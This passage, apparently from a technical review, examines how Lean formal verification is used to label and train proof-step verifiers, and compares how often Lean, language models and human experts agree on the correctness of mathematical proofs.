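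Learning to solve problems did not make the model better at checking solutions. The copy trained on final answers went from 30.0% to 47.5% on its own validation problems, but it was no better than the untrained model on LeanPRM-Bench and scored lower on all four outside benchmarks. So the gains from LeanPRM don't come simply from more reinforcement learning on mathematics.

### Picking the best of sixteen

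A verifier can also help by choosing among several attempts at a problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested this on IMO-GradingBench by drawing 16 proofs of the same theorem and picking one at random from those the verifier accepted. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the verifier trained on LeanPRM, 33.2% with the one trained on PRM800K, and 32.4% with no verifier. The PRM800K verifier helped little because it accepted about 79% of all proofs, when only 30% were correct.

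A gain of 3.5 points is small, about one extra correct choice in 30 problems. This is partly because the verifier outputs only a yes or no. If it accepts ten of the sixteen proofs, it can't rank those ten. A verifier with a graded score might gain more from the same training.

Training on LeanPRM helped models of all three sizes that the team tried, but going from 4 to 8 billion parameters made little difference.

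| Parameters | LeanPRM-Bench, before and after | IMO-GradingBench, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 22.7 → 54.0 | 48.4 → 58.4 |
| 4 billion | 48.2 → 74.7 | 53.8 → 66.4 |
| 8 billion | 45.7 → 75.0 | 58.4 → 67.2 |

On Hard2Verify, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.7, below the 4-billion-parameter model's 72.8, largely because 9% of its answers were unreadable. On ProcessBench, its score was the same after training as before. At this budget, performance seems to be limited by the data or the amount of training rather than by model size.

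### How much of the gain comes from Lean

The experiment compares two datasets that differ in more than their labels. LeanPRM contains proofs by recent Claude models, while PRM800K contains a much older model's short solutions to problems with a final answer. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench look more like LeanPRM, so a verifier might do better on them after training on a few thousand proofs with labels from almost any competent source.

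The missing experiment would train a second verifier on labels that a strong model gives the same proofs without Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run it. Lean's labels might not produce the better verifier. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that automatic step labels can still be worse than labels from model judges or people. Claude Opus 5 scores 81.8 on IMO-GradingBench with no training for the task, so a small model trained on its verdicts might grade olympiad proofs better than LeanPRM does. The case for Lean would then depend on proofs that no available judge can grade reliably, and the experiment doesn't include those.

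All the incorrect proofs also come from Claude models. Other models, and people, probably make mistakes that are rare in this dataset. The team trained each verifier only once. The published error margins come from repeating the test, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. I doubt that variation would erase a 14-point gap, but it could matter for the 4-point gap on PRMBench.

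### FoVer: train on formal steps, test on prose

FoVer, a method from Kamoi and colleagues, avoids the question of whether prose and formal code match by training the verifier on formal proofs and then testing it on prose. The training set has 40,000 steps written by two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Half are steps in logic puzzles, which the automatic solver Z3 checks, and half come from Isabelle proofs about grade-school word problems.

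FoVer checks each step separately. Suppose the given facts are $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $A$, and a solution derives $B$ from $A \to B$ and $A$, then derives $C$ from $B$ and $A \to B$. Z3 finds a case in which $B$ and $A \to B$ are true and $C$ is false, so the second step is wrong. $C$ does follow from the given facts, but not from the two that the step cites. The theorem `last_step` in the previous section let this kind of error through, but FoVer catches it because every step has to name its premises.

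For the word problems, FoVer checks each step separately by replacing the proofs of all the other steps with Isabelle's `sorry`. A valid step after an error therefore counts as correct, whereas LeanPRM would mark it incorrect. Checking steps separately can miss errors that appear only in the proof as a whole. For example, if a solution assumed the conclusion and then derived it from that assumption, each step would pass. Kamoi and colleagues left out logic problems that involve temporary assumptions, such as those used in proofs by contradiction.

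The training also made the verifiers better at judging prose. On ProcessBench, Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a verifier scores a correct step higher than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The Llama verifier improved from 67.4% to 77.3% and the Qwen verifier from 75.9% to 85.8%. They suggest that the training transfers because the verifier outputs a single word, "correct" or "incorrect", for both formal and informal input.

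As with LeanPRM, better error detection only slightly improved the choice of solutions. With seven attempts per problem, average accuracy on four sets of math problems rose from 53.0% to 54.7% using the Llama verifier and from 64.8% to 66.2% using the Qwen verifier.

Training on Lean's labels can also make a verifier penalize harmless imprecision. One solution needed an integer between 4.2 and $245/45 = 5.444\ldots$, and it rounded the upper bound to 5.44. The rounding couldn't affect the answer, but training lowered the Llama verifier's score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68.

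### Theorem Prover as a Judge: one verdict per solution

In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) use Lean to choose training data for models that solve problems, so their method doesn't produce a verifier. Two versions of GPT-4o answer each question, and GPT-4o translates the answers into Lean. Lean checks the steps, but the method keeps only one verdict for the whole solution. If both answers pass, they become examples to imitate. If one passes and Lean rejects the other, they become a pair that trains the model to prefer the answer that passed. The final set has 2,562 examples and 473 pairs.

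Here the translator does get Lean's error messages and can retry up to five times, which raised the share of runnable translations from 60% to 87%. The feedback doesn't remove errors from the training data as it would in LeanPRM, because the answer is already written and only the translation changes. But a translator that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result may also correct the answer's mistakes in the translation.

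In a check on 54 solutions, Lean's verdict agreed with a human annotator's 46 times, while OpenAI's o1-mini, judging without Lean, agreed 35 times. The published table doesn't reliably show how the errors divide between false acceptances and false rejections, because it lists 35 correct solutions for one judge and 32 for the other, although both supposedly graded the same set. The table's axes may have been swapped, since reversing them would make the totals match.

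The benefit for the trained models was mostly small. Llama 3.1 8B went from 82.38% to 83.75% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, though the older Llama 2 7B gained 20 points on an easier set. Leang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 only to imitate solutions, without the preference pairs, which match a verified solution with a rejected one. The model scored 81.55% on GSM8K after training on solutions that Lean had verified, and 80.87% after training on solutions that Lean had rejected. Both scores are below its score before training, and they differ by less than one point. Lean's verdicts helped only when the model also learned from the pairs.

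## How often formal and informal verdicts on proofs agree

When two judges grade the same proofs, their raw agreement is the share of proofs on which they give the same verdict. This share can be high even if one of them reads nothing. If 90% of the proofs are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a perfect judge 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the raw agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement to expect if the two judges kept their usual acceptance rates but gave unrelated verdicts:

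$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = uv + (1-u)(1-v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the shares of proofs that the two judges accept. The judge that accepts everything has $u = 1$, so with $v = 0.9$ both $p_o$ and $p_e$ are 0.9 and kappa is 0.

Researchers have compared verdicts on proofs from Lean and a model, Lean and human experts, and a model and human experts. In these comparisons, Lean's verdicts also depend on a model, which has to write the Lean code before Lean can check it.

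### An audit of 99 labelled proofs

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit the labels in LeanPRM. They gave the model 100 proofs without the labels, taken from the dataset before they removed purely formal failures, and had it name the first incorrect or unjustified step in each, if any. Opus 5 gave a usable answer for 99.

| | Opus 5 finds no error | Opus 5 finds an error |
|---|---:|---:|
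| Pipeline label: correct | 51 | 1 |
| Pipeline label: incorrect | 20 | 27 |

The two agree on 78 of the 99 proofs, or 78.8%. The pipeline accepted 52.5% of them and Opus 5 accepted 71.7%, so

$$p_e = 0.525 \times 0.717 + 0.475 \times 0.283 \approx 0.511, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.788 - 0.511}{1 - 0.511} \approx 0.57.$$

Of the 21 disagreements in the table, 20 concern proofs that the pipeline rejected. Kappa does not reflect this imbalance, and would be almost the same if the disagreements had split evenly. Opus 5 agreed with 98% of the "correct" labels but only 57% of the "incorrect" ones, so an evaluator could reasonably trust the "correct" labels and treat the "incorrect" ones as provisional.

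Even 57% may overstate agreement, because a proof counts as an agreement if Opus 5 found an error anywhere in it, not necessarily at the step where Lean failed.

### Formal failures and mathematical ones

To find out where the disagreements came from, the team ran another audit on single steps. They took 30 steps from each of six error classes, all of which the pipeline had marked as the first error in their proofs. Opus 5 judged whether each marked step was true and adequately justified, assuming the earlier steps were right.

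| Error class | Type | Sound, according to Opus 5 | Share of all incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Formal | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Misapplied library theorem | Formal | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other | Formal | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Misused automation | Formal | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

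This audit led the team to remove all the formal failures, but it also casts doubt on much of what they kept. Opus 5 considered 26 of the 60 steps in the two audited mathematical classes sound, or 43%, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 56%. Those classes supply roughly half of the 4,264 incorrect proofs in the final dataset. If Opus 5 is right, more than 900 of those proofs have a sound step marked as their first error, not counting any in the four unaudited mathematical classes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these steps are correct, and that their Lean lines failed for formal reasons that the classifying model mistook for mathematical errors.

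Opus 5 may also have been too lenient, since other Claude models wrote the proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as judges of their own and each other's proofs, and three were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3, for example, judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and at least 84.8% of those by each of the others. Nobody has shown that this weakness extends to models from the same family, but a human audit of even 60 steps would have been better evidence.

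### Twenty-six proofs that four models label differently

On LeanPRM-Bench, all four commercial models from the previous section disagreed with the reference labels on the same 26 of the 200 proofs. A single differing step label counts as a disagreement, so the models did not necessarily agree with each other on those proofs.

The paper's appendix treats the reference labels as correct and lists these proofs as ones the models misjudge. It discusses a few in detail and attributes the remaining cases to the checker's conventions, such as marking the last step of an unfinished proof incorrect. The unfinished 19-step proof described earlier is one of the 26. No human expert reviewed the disputed proofs.

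The appendix does give a mathematical reason in one case. The theorem is that any 1985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all less than 26 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Nine primes are less than 26, so each number has one of $2^9 = 512$ parity patterns, which record the primes that divide it an odd number of times. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 is an induction meant to show that any $n$ of these numbers contain at least $(n-512)/2$ separate pairs with matching patterns. Lean rejected the line for this step, and according to the appendix the written argument does not justify the count.

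But it does seem to. Among more than 512 numbers, two must share a pattern. Setting that pair aside leaves $n-2$ numbers, so the total is at least

$$1 + \frac{(n-2)-512}{2} = \frac{n-512}{2}.$$

With 512 numbers or fewer the bound is zero or negative, and there is nothing to prove.

The gap is in step 6, where the proof switches from counting pairs to counting the square roots of their products. Different pairs can share a root, so there may be fewer roots than pairs, and the proof doesn't account for this. For example, $1 \times 16$ and $2 \times 8$ both equal $4^2$. The repair is easy, because the four numbers then already multiply to $4^4$. The Lean line for step 5 indexes the pairs by their roots, so the problem appears one step earlier in the formal proof than in the prose.

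Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both raised their first objection at step 6, while Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. The benchmark marks Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrong, but their verdict looks like a better reading of the prose than the reference label.

A small verifier from the longer training run on Lean labels matched all the labels on 8 of the 26 proofs, including this one. The appendix presents this as a success, but the verifier may have learned where Lean code tends to break instead of where the prose does. The pipeline labelled two of the eight proofs correct throughout, while all four commercial models found fault with them. The case for the Lean labels is stronger on those two because Lean accepted every line, and the main doubt is whether the prose gives as much justification as the code.

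Lean and the commercial models do agree on plain calculation errors. One proof relied on a false algebraic identity. Lean rejected it and all four commercial models flagged it, but the small verifier accepted it.

### Student proofs under Lean and expert review

*LeanSide* compares Lean's verdicts with those of people. In 23 sessions, students in a linear algebra course wrote 137 proofs, which the system translated into Lean step by step. Two researchers who knew the course reviewed the proofs and the Lean code, and the instructor settled their disagreements. The reviewers judged 56 proofs fully correct, 57 to have at least one wrong step, and 24 correct as far as they went but incomplete. The system marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it failed to accept 27% of them. The paper reports that the system accepted very few bad proofs but gives no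 count.

The reviewers also judged each step separately, for both faithfulness and accuracy.

| | Steps that experts marked correct | Steps that experts marked incorrect |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translated unfaithfully | 18 | 22 |
| Translated faithfully | 1,020 | 95 |
| Faithful, but the system's verdict was wrong | 40 | 1 |

The system agreed with the experts on 96% of the faithfully translated steps (kappa of about 0.80). The only step it wrongly accepted was one it had classed as a repetition of a known fact and never sent to Lean.

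The 96% excludes unfaithful translations, which were much more common among incorrect steps (19%) than among correct ones (2%). Often a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices didn't match. The Lean statement wouldn't compile with the slip in it, so the translating model fixed the student's mistake while revising the statement until it compiled. Lean could then verify a claim that the student had not made. If Lean verified all 22 altered incorrect steps, the system accepted 23 of the 117 incorrect steps instead of 1 of 95. Also assuming the worst case for the 18 unfaithful correct steps would lower kappa to about 0.66.

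False rejections had more ordinary causes. The system's prover relied on a small library of lemmas built around the expected solutions, so it could fail on an unusual method or a true but unnecessary statement. Students also left out types that a human reader would infer. A student might write $P = U\Sigma V$ without saying that these are matrices, and the translator could treat them as real numbers.

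A false rejection rate of 4% per step becomes serious over a whole proof. The proofs averaged about 8.5 steps, so if false rejections were independent, about 29% of correct proofs of that length would have at least one. The actual figure was 20%, perhaps because false rejections cluster in certain proofs.

Experts may also reject a prose proof when the Lean code beside it is correct. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), reviewers gave separate verdicts on the prose and the code of 137 solutions to research-level problems in number theory. Of the 43 solutions whose Lean code had no placeholders or added axioms, 25 had correct code and 21 had a correct prose proof, so at least four had correct code but incorrect prose.

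*Magenta* (2026), a system that solves olympiad problems with Lean's help, guards against this by having a model compare the code with the informal solution after Lean accepts a proof. The model returns "incomplete" if the code omits part of the argument. This check adds another model's judgment of the kind discussed in the section on faithfulness.

### True steps without a justification

Formal and informal verdicts sometimes disagree even though nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a proof says, without explanation, that $n(n+1)$ is even. The claim is true because one of two consecutive numbers is even. A model writing paired steps might give the claim either of these Lean proofs.

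```lean
-- Lean rejects this one: omega handles only linear arithmetic.
theorem attempt_one (n : ℕ) : n * (n + 1) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega

-- Lean accepts this one, which cites a library theorem.
theorem attempt_two (n : ℕ) : n * (n + 1) % 2 = 0 :=
  Nat.even_iff.mp (Nat.even_mul_succ_self n)
```

The sentence is the same both times, so Lean's verdict depends on something that the prose doesn't show. An olympiad grader would accept the sentence, while a teacher in a first course on proofs might want the reason. Both are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about how much a proof has to spell out.

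Each study sets its own rule for steps that lack detail or justification. In *LeanSide*, reviewers followed the course rubric and could mark a mathematically valid step incorrect if its level of detail didn't fit. The guidelines for the Open Proof Corpus specify which omissions a correct proof may contain, to keep graders from being too strict. LeanPRM aims to mark the first unjustified step, even if its claim is true. ProcessBench, where the verifier trained on Lean labels scored lower than the one trained on human labels, is more lenient and counts an unexplained step as an error only if the omission makes the solution invalid.

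A verifier trained on LeanPRM should therefore flag errors too early on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured this at three points in their longer training run. Out of 3,400 test cases, the number flagged before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. The rise fits their untested explanation for the verifier's lower score on this benchmark, although the training data also changed during the run.

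The step audit suggests another explanation. If a large share of the "incorrect" training labels are on sound, well-justified steps, the verifier may have learned to object to good steps. Checking whether the steps in a sample of the early objections lack a justification could help tell the two explanations apart.

### Models and human graders

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or national finalists, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently at a rate $q$, then $(1-q)^2 + q^2 = 0.904$, so $q$ is about 5%. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, not from different standards.

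On 292 of these proofs, GPT-5's verdict matched the human label 89.3% of the time, and the majority of five GPT-5 verdicts matched it 90.8% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore describe models as human-level judges. If errors are independent, as assumed above, even a perfect judge would match the labels only about 95% of the time, because some labels are wrong. The claim covers only yes-or-no verdicts on mostly high-school competition problems.

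In the more recent *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had several models grade proofs from IMO-GradingBench with a reference solution, counting 6 or 7 out of 7 as a pass. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, agreed with the human pass or fail decision on 87.3% of the benchmark's 1,000 proofs (kappa 0.717). Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% of a sample of 200 (kappa 0.680), at about 46 times the cost. The sample is too small to show which model agrees with human graders more often.

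Many of the remaining disputes came from the grading scale. Grayzel's strictest rule, which required three models to pass a proof, passed 45 proofs that humans had failed. Humans had given 32 of these a 4 or a 5, but the models could answer only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round. When GPT-5.5 regraded 40 disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, its grades agreed with the human's on 22 and the models' on 18. The verdict typically depended on a specific technical question, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

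Model graders can also avoid intermediate marks when the scale includes them. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that an existing automatic grader often gave full marks to proofs that humans had graded "almost" correct. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement on the full scale from 0 to 7 with a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Their two human annotators reached 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models they tested.

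Official olympiad grading provides a small but demanding test. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reports that in 2026 the International Mathematical Olympiad's own graders marked a system's proofs. Two separate model-based evaluations had credited its solutions to Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each solution one point out of seven.

Agreement is lower on research problems. In the study by Sorani and colleagues, three smaller commercial models graded the prose proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and matched the human verdict 66.2% of the time. The best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched it 73.7%. Only one person graded each part of a submission, with help from model-written summaries and OpenAI's Codex, so the human verdicts were not fully independent of models.

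### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table lists some of these results. The baseline is the agreement a judge would reach by always giving the most common reference verdict. Several kappas are calculated from published counts. GPT-5's is a range because its published accuracy doesn't show how its errors divide between verdicts.

| Comparison | Items | Raw agreement | Baseline | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
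| LeanPRM pipeline and Claude Opus 5 | 99 proofs | 79% | 53% | 0.57 |
| *LeanSide* and experts | 1,115 faithfully translated steps | 96% | 91% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 and human judges, Open Proof Corpus | 292 proofs | 89% | 64% | 0.75–0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and experts, IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 proofs | 87% | 66% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash and experts, ProofBench | 435 proofs | 88% | 78% | 0.61 |
| Three models and experts, Ramanujan Challenge | 137 proofs, three grades | 66% | 39% | 0.50 |

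The raw figures don't show that Lean agrees with experts better than GPT-5 does. The *LeanSide* figure is for single steps, most of which are correct, so accepting every step would give 91% agreement. Raw agreement is also misleading in the two DeepSeek rows. It is slightly higher on ProofBench than on IMO-GradingBench, but kappa is clearly lower, because fewer of the ProofBench proofs are correct and a judge can get high raw agreement there by failing nearly all of them.

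Kappa makes agreement easier to compare across different base rates, but the tasks still differ. A judge who chooses among three grades has more ways to disagree than one who chooses between two. Grayzel's models had a reference solution and decided whether a proof deserved at least a 6. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested commercial models on the same benchmark without a reference solution, and those models had to decide whether a proof was fully correct.

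The choice of measure can reverse a ranking based on the same verdicts. On IMO-GradingBench, Grayzel's rule that all three models must pass a proof has higher raw agreement than a majority vote of the same models (87.9% versus 86.3%) but lower balanced accuracy (85.4% versus 87.5%).

Grades also depend on the model version. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) had two versions of Google's Gemini grade the same proofs with the same marking schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades were on average 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which were closer to the human grades.

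None of these studies supports a fair ranking of Lean, models and experts. That would require verdicts from all three on the same proofs, under one written standard for omissions, with the Lean translations checked for faithfulness.

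## When most informal proofs get no formal verdict

An evaluator can compare two judges only on work that both have judged, and Lean gives no verdict on many informal proofs. Three causes were mentioned earlier: ill-typed statements (such as one that compares a number with a set), gaps in Mathlib, and failed proof searches. The translating model may also fail to write any usable Lean.

Bourigault and colleagues counted these outcomes when they tested COVCAL, their rule for trusting a Lean proof. They used 378 problems from MATH-500, excluding those that asked for a proof, depended on a diagram or had an awkwardly formatted answer. A model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a second model tried to state in Lean that the resulting answers were correct. The table covers 1,403 different answers.

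| Outcome | Answers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No usable Lean statement | 741 | 52.8% |
| Ill-typed statement | 251 | 17.9% |
| Well-formed statement, no proof found | 271 | 19.3% |
| Search timed out | 0 | 0% |
| Proved | 140 | 10.0% |

The first row probably includes answers that the system never tried to translate, because it attempted only the four most common answers to each problem. The search was limited despite the lack of timeouts. It ran through a fixed list of standard tactics with 20 seconds for each script, so a true statement that needed a longer argument would have ended up in the third row.

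Each problem has only one right answer, so most of the 1,403 answers are wrong and should have no Lean proof. Counting by problem gives a better idea of how many proofs are missing. Lean proved an answer to 105 of the 378 problems (28%), so the right answers to the other 273 had no proof.

### Counting unresolved work as wrong

Suppose an evaluator labels every answer without a Lean proof as wrong. Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer, is right on about 91% of these problems (344). Lean proved at most 105 of those answers, so the evaluator would label at least 239 right answers as wrong.

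A perfect verifier scored against these labels would seem to accept hundreds of wrong answers. A verifier trained on them would learn which problems suit the translator, which it could often tell from the prose. It might give a low score to a solution with many cosines even if every line were correct.

### How COVCAL decides whether to trust a proof

COVCAL measures how much of the model's output Lean has managed to decide. It first groups equivalent answers into classes, so that 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 count as one. The weight of a class, $Q_c$, is the share of the 32 solutions that end in that answer. Typed coverage is the total weight of the classes with a well-formed Lean statement, and proved coverage is the total weight of the classes with a proof:

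$$C_{\text{typ}} = \sum_{c\ \text{well formed}} Q_c, \qquad C_{\text{prf}} = \sum_{c\ \text{proved}} Q_c.$$

The margin compares the heaviest proved class, $c^+$, with its strongest unresolved rival, which is the heaviest class without a proof:

$$M = Q_{c^+} - \max_{c\ \text{unproved}} Q_c.$$

Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions end in 1/2, eight in 3/4 and four in 1. Lean proves the statement for 3/4, accepts the statement for 1/2 as well formed but finds no proof, and rejects the statement for 1. Typed coverage is then $28/32 = 0.875$, proved coverage is $8/32 = 0.25$, and the margin is $0.25 - 0.625 = -0.375$.

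COVCAL accepts the heaviest proved answer if typed coverage, proved coverage and the margin all reach preset thresholds and Lean hasn't proved two different answers. Otherwise it abstains, and a system that must answer can fall back on self-consistency. The table shows three of the paper's examples.

| Problem | Most common answer | What Lean proved | Margin | COVCAL |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| The 2003rd odd number | 4005 (100% of solutions) | $2 \cdot 2003 - 1 = 4005$ | 1 | Accepts 4005, correctly |
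| A product of four cosines | 1/16 (84%) | Nothing | None | Abstains, though 1/16 is right |
| The side of a triangle inscribed in a parabola | $16\sqrt{3}$ (88%) | $16 = 16$, for the answer 16 (3%) | −0.84 | Abstains, and $16\sqrt{3}$ is right |

In the last example, the translator wrote a trivial identity. The problem was visible in the margin because almost none of the solutions ended in 16.

### An unresolved rival can't be ruled out

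Bourigault and colleagues also prove a limit on what Lean's output can establish. Suppose Lean has proved a class $c_s$, but some solutions end in another class, $c_u$, and the output doesn't prove $c_u$, refute it or show that it is the same answer as $c_s$. Then this output alone cannot certify $c_s$ as the right answer to the problem.

The proof compares two situations, one where the right answer is $c_s$ and one where it is $c_u$. Lean's output is the same in both, because Lean returned no verdict on $c_u$. Any procedure that uses only that output must therefore choose the same answer in both, and if it chooses $c_s$, it is wrong in the second. To avoid this, an evaluator has to settle $c_u$, assume it is wrong, use outside information such as human labels, or abstain.

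A proof that the answer is 3/4 rules out 1/2, provided that the formal statement is faithful and the problem has only one answer. The second situation can arise only because Lean may have proved a different claim from the problem's, so the proposition is mostly about translation. An unresolved rival answer is harmless if the statement is faithful, and the proof is worthless if it isn't, even when there is no rival. A popular rival is still a useful warning that the translation may be wrong.

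### Results on 378 problems

The next table groups the problems by proved coverage. The numbers of correct answers are reconstructed from the published percentages.

| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with a proof | Heaviest proved answer correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 25% | 283 | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 82 (96%) |

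Bourigault and colleagues call the drop from 96% to 20% a coverage cliff. The lower figure comes from ten problems, so its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Even so, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Lean may contribute little to the 96%. When at least three quarters of the solutions end in a proved answer, the heaviest proved answer is nearly always the one self-consistency would select anyway. When fewer than a quarter do, the proved answer is usually a minority answer. Since the most common answer is right 91% of the time, a minority answer is usually wrong, whether or not it has a proof.

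Simpler methods also did well. Choosing a proved answer when there was one and the most common answer otherwise was 89.1% accurate, slightly worse than self-consistency alone at 91.0%. A rule that ignored Lean and abstained when the model's confidence was low answered 89% of the test problems and got 97% of those right, while COVCAL answered 21% and got 93% of those right.

Switching the translator to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. COVCAL then answered about 48% of the test problems, and 98% of those answers were right. With the 32-billion-parameter version, only 64% of problems had a proof. That version wrote well-formed statements about as often as the smaller one, but the fixed list of tactics proved fewer of them.

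Those extra proofs may not all be useful. The audit of the first translator judged only about 43% of its proved statements faithful, and a model that wrote more trivial statements like $16 = 16$ would also have more proofs. The larger Goedel model may even have had fewer proofs because it stated the problems more fully.

### Certifying a maximum error rate

COVCAL can attach a guarantee to the answers it accepts, such as 95% confidence that no more than 15% of them are wrong. To get this guarantee, the evaluator runs the rule on calibration problems with known answers and counts the accepted answers, $m$, and the errors among them, $k$. The upper bound $U$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability only $\alpha$, here 5%. If there are no errors, this means

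$$(1-U)^m = \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad U = 1 - \alpha^{1/m}.$$

With 30 accepted answers and no errors, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or 9.5%.

This assumes that the evaluator chose the thresholds before looking at the calibration results. Bourigault and colleagues considered five values for each of the three thresholds, and one of the 125 combinations could show no errors by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing $\alpha$ by 125, giving 0.0004. The same 30 error-free answers then give a bound of 23%.

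| | One threshold combination | Best of 125 combinations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of $\alpha$ | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| Upper bound with 30 answers and no errors | 9.5% | 23.0% |
| Error-free answers needed for a 15% bound | 19 | 49 |

COVCAL accepted about 32 answers to the 151 calibration problems, so it was unlikely to reach the 49 it needed, and the corrected method failed to certify a 15% error rate on any of 20 random splits of the data. On one split, the most permissive suitable thresholds accepted 35 answers with one error, which gave a bound of 25.7%. With the 8-billion-parameter Goedel translator, COVCAL accepted about 72 answers, enough to allow one error, and certification succeeded on 17 of the 20 splits.

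Another method avoids the correction by choosing the thresholds on a separate set of 76 problems and testing only that choice on the calibration set. With 35 answers and one error, the bound falls to about 13%. The method succeeded on 12 of the 20 splits with the first translator and on all 20 with the smaller Goedel model.

Both guarantees apply only to problems drawn from the same population as the calibration set, and only to the answers that COVCAL accepts. They are about whether the answers are right, so they can hold even if many of the Lean statements are unfaithful.

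COVCAL helped least on harder problems, where help would have been most useful. On 164 problems from the American competitions AMC and AIME, self-consistency was right only 40% of the time. Lean proved an answer to about 11% of the test problems, and neither method could certify a 10% error rate.

### Selection by formalizability

An evaluator who drops unresolved proofs avoids mislabeling them, but the calibration set then contains only proofs that Lean could resolve. These may be unusually easy for a prose verifier to judge.

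Suppose a verifier reads 1,000 informal proofs, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong. A formal check settles 300 of the right proofs and 100 of the wrong ones. The verifier accepts 5% of the wrong proofs that the check settled and 30% of the other 300. Calibration reports a false acceptance rate of 5%, but the true rate is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 100 + 0.30 \times 300}{400} = \frac{95}{400} = 23.75\%.$$

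Collecting more formal verdicts of the same kind would only make the estimate of 5% more precise.

The mistake also distorts the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of the right proofs, whether or not a formal check can settle them. It then accepts 635 of the 1,000 proofs. Correcting 63.5% with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10% gives an estimate of about 69% right. The true share is 60%, so the uncorrected 63.5% is closer.

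Formal verdicts can also be harder to get for wrong work than for correct work. COVCAL searches only for proofs, not refutations, so its Lean results alone could not label any answer wrong. A calibration set without wrong items cannot be used to estimate the false acceptance rate.

In Bourigault and colleagues' data, Lean's average proved coverage fell from 44% on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 16% on the hardest. It also varied by field.

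| Field | Problems | Typed coverage | Proved coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number theory | 60 | 68.4% | 31.4% |
| Combinatorics | 30 | 62.1% | 28.1% |
| Algebra | 241 | 66.3% | 23.4% |
| Geometry | 24 | 49.0% | 19.4% |
| Calculus and analysis | 23 | 28.1% | 5.3% |

Only two of the calculus and analysis problems had a proved answer. Combinatorics had fairly high coverage, but its proved answers were right only 70% of the time, the lowest rate of the five fields. Perhaps the translator often reduced a counting problem to its final arithmetic step. The figures come from one small translator and short competition problems, so they are weak evidence about research mathematics.

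Benchmark designers can introduce a similar selection on purpose. Problems on Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization are supposed to be statable mostly with existing Mathlib definitions. This rule is sensible for comparing provers, but if a prose verifier were calibrated on those problems, its error rates would remain unknown in areas where Mathlib lacks the definitions.

### What corrections from medical testing can fix

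Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a quick test with a biopsy and only some patients have the biopsy. The resulting error is called verification bias. A standard correction is to group patients by test result, find the share of biopsied patients in each group who are ill, and assume the same share among the rest of that group.

Reweighting works for proofs if the verifier's verdict determines which ones get a formal check. Suppose the verifier accepts 80 of 400 wrong proofs. To save money, the evaluator formally checks every accepted proof but only a random tenth of the rejected ones, and every check is conclusive. The checks cover all 80 accepted wrong proofs and about 32 of the 320 rejected ones, so the raw false acceptance rate is $80/112$, or 71%. Counting each checked rejection ten times gives the correct rate of $80/400$, or 20%.

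The correction fails if some proofs are simply harder to formalize. These are the 1,000 proofs from the earlier example.

| | Checked: right | Checked: wrong | No formal verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Verifier accepts | 270 | 5 | 360 |
| Verifier rejects | 30 | 95 | 240 |

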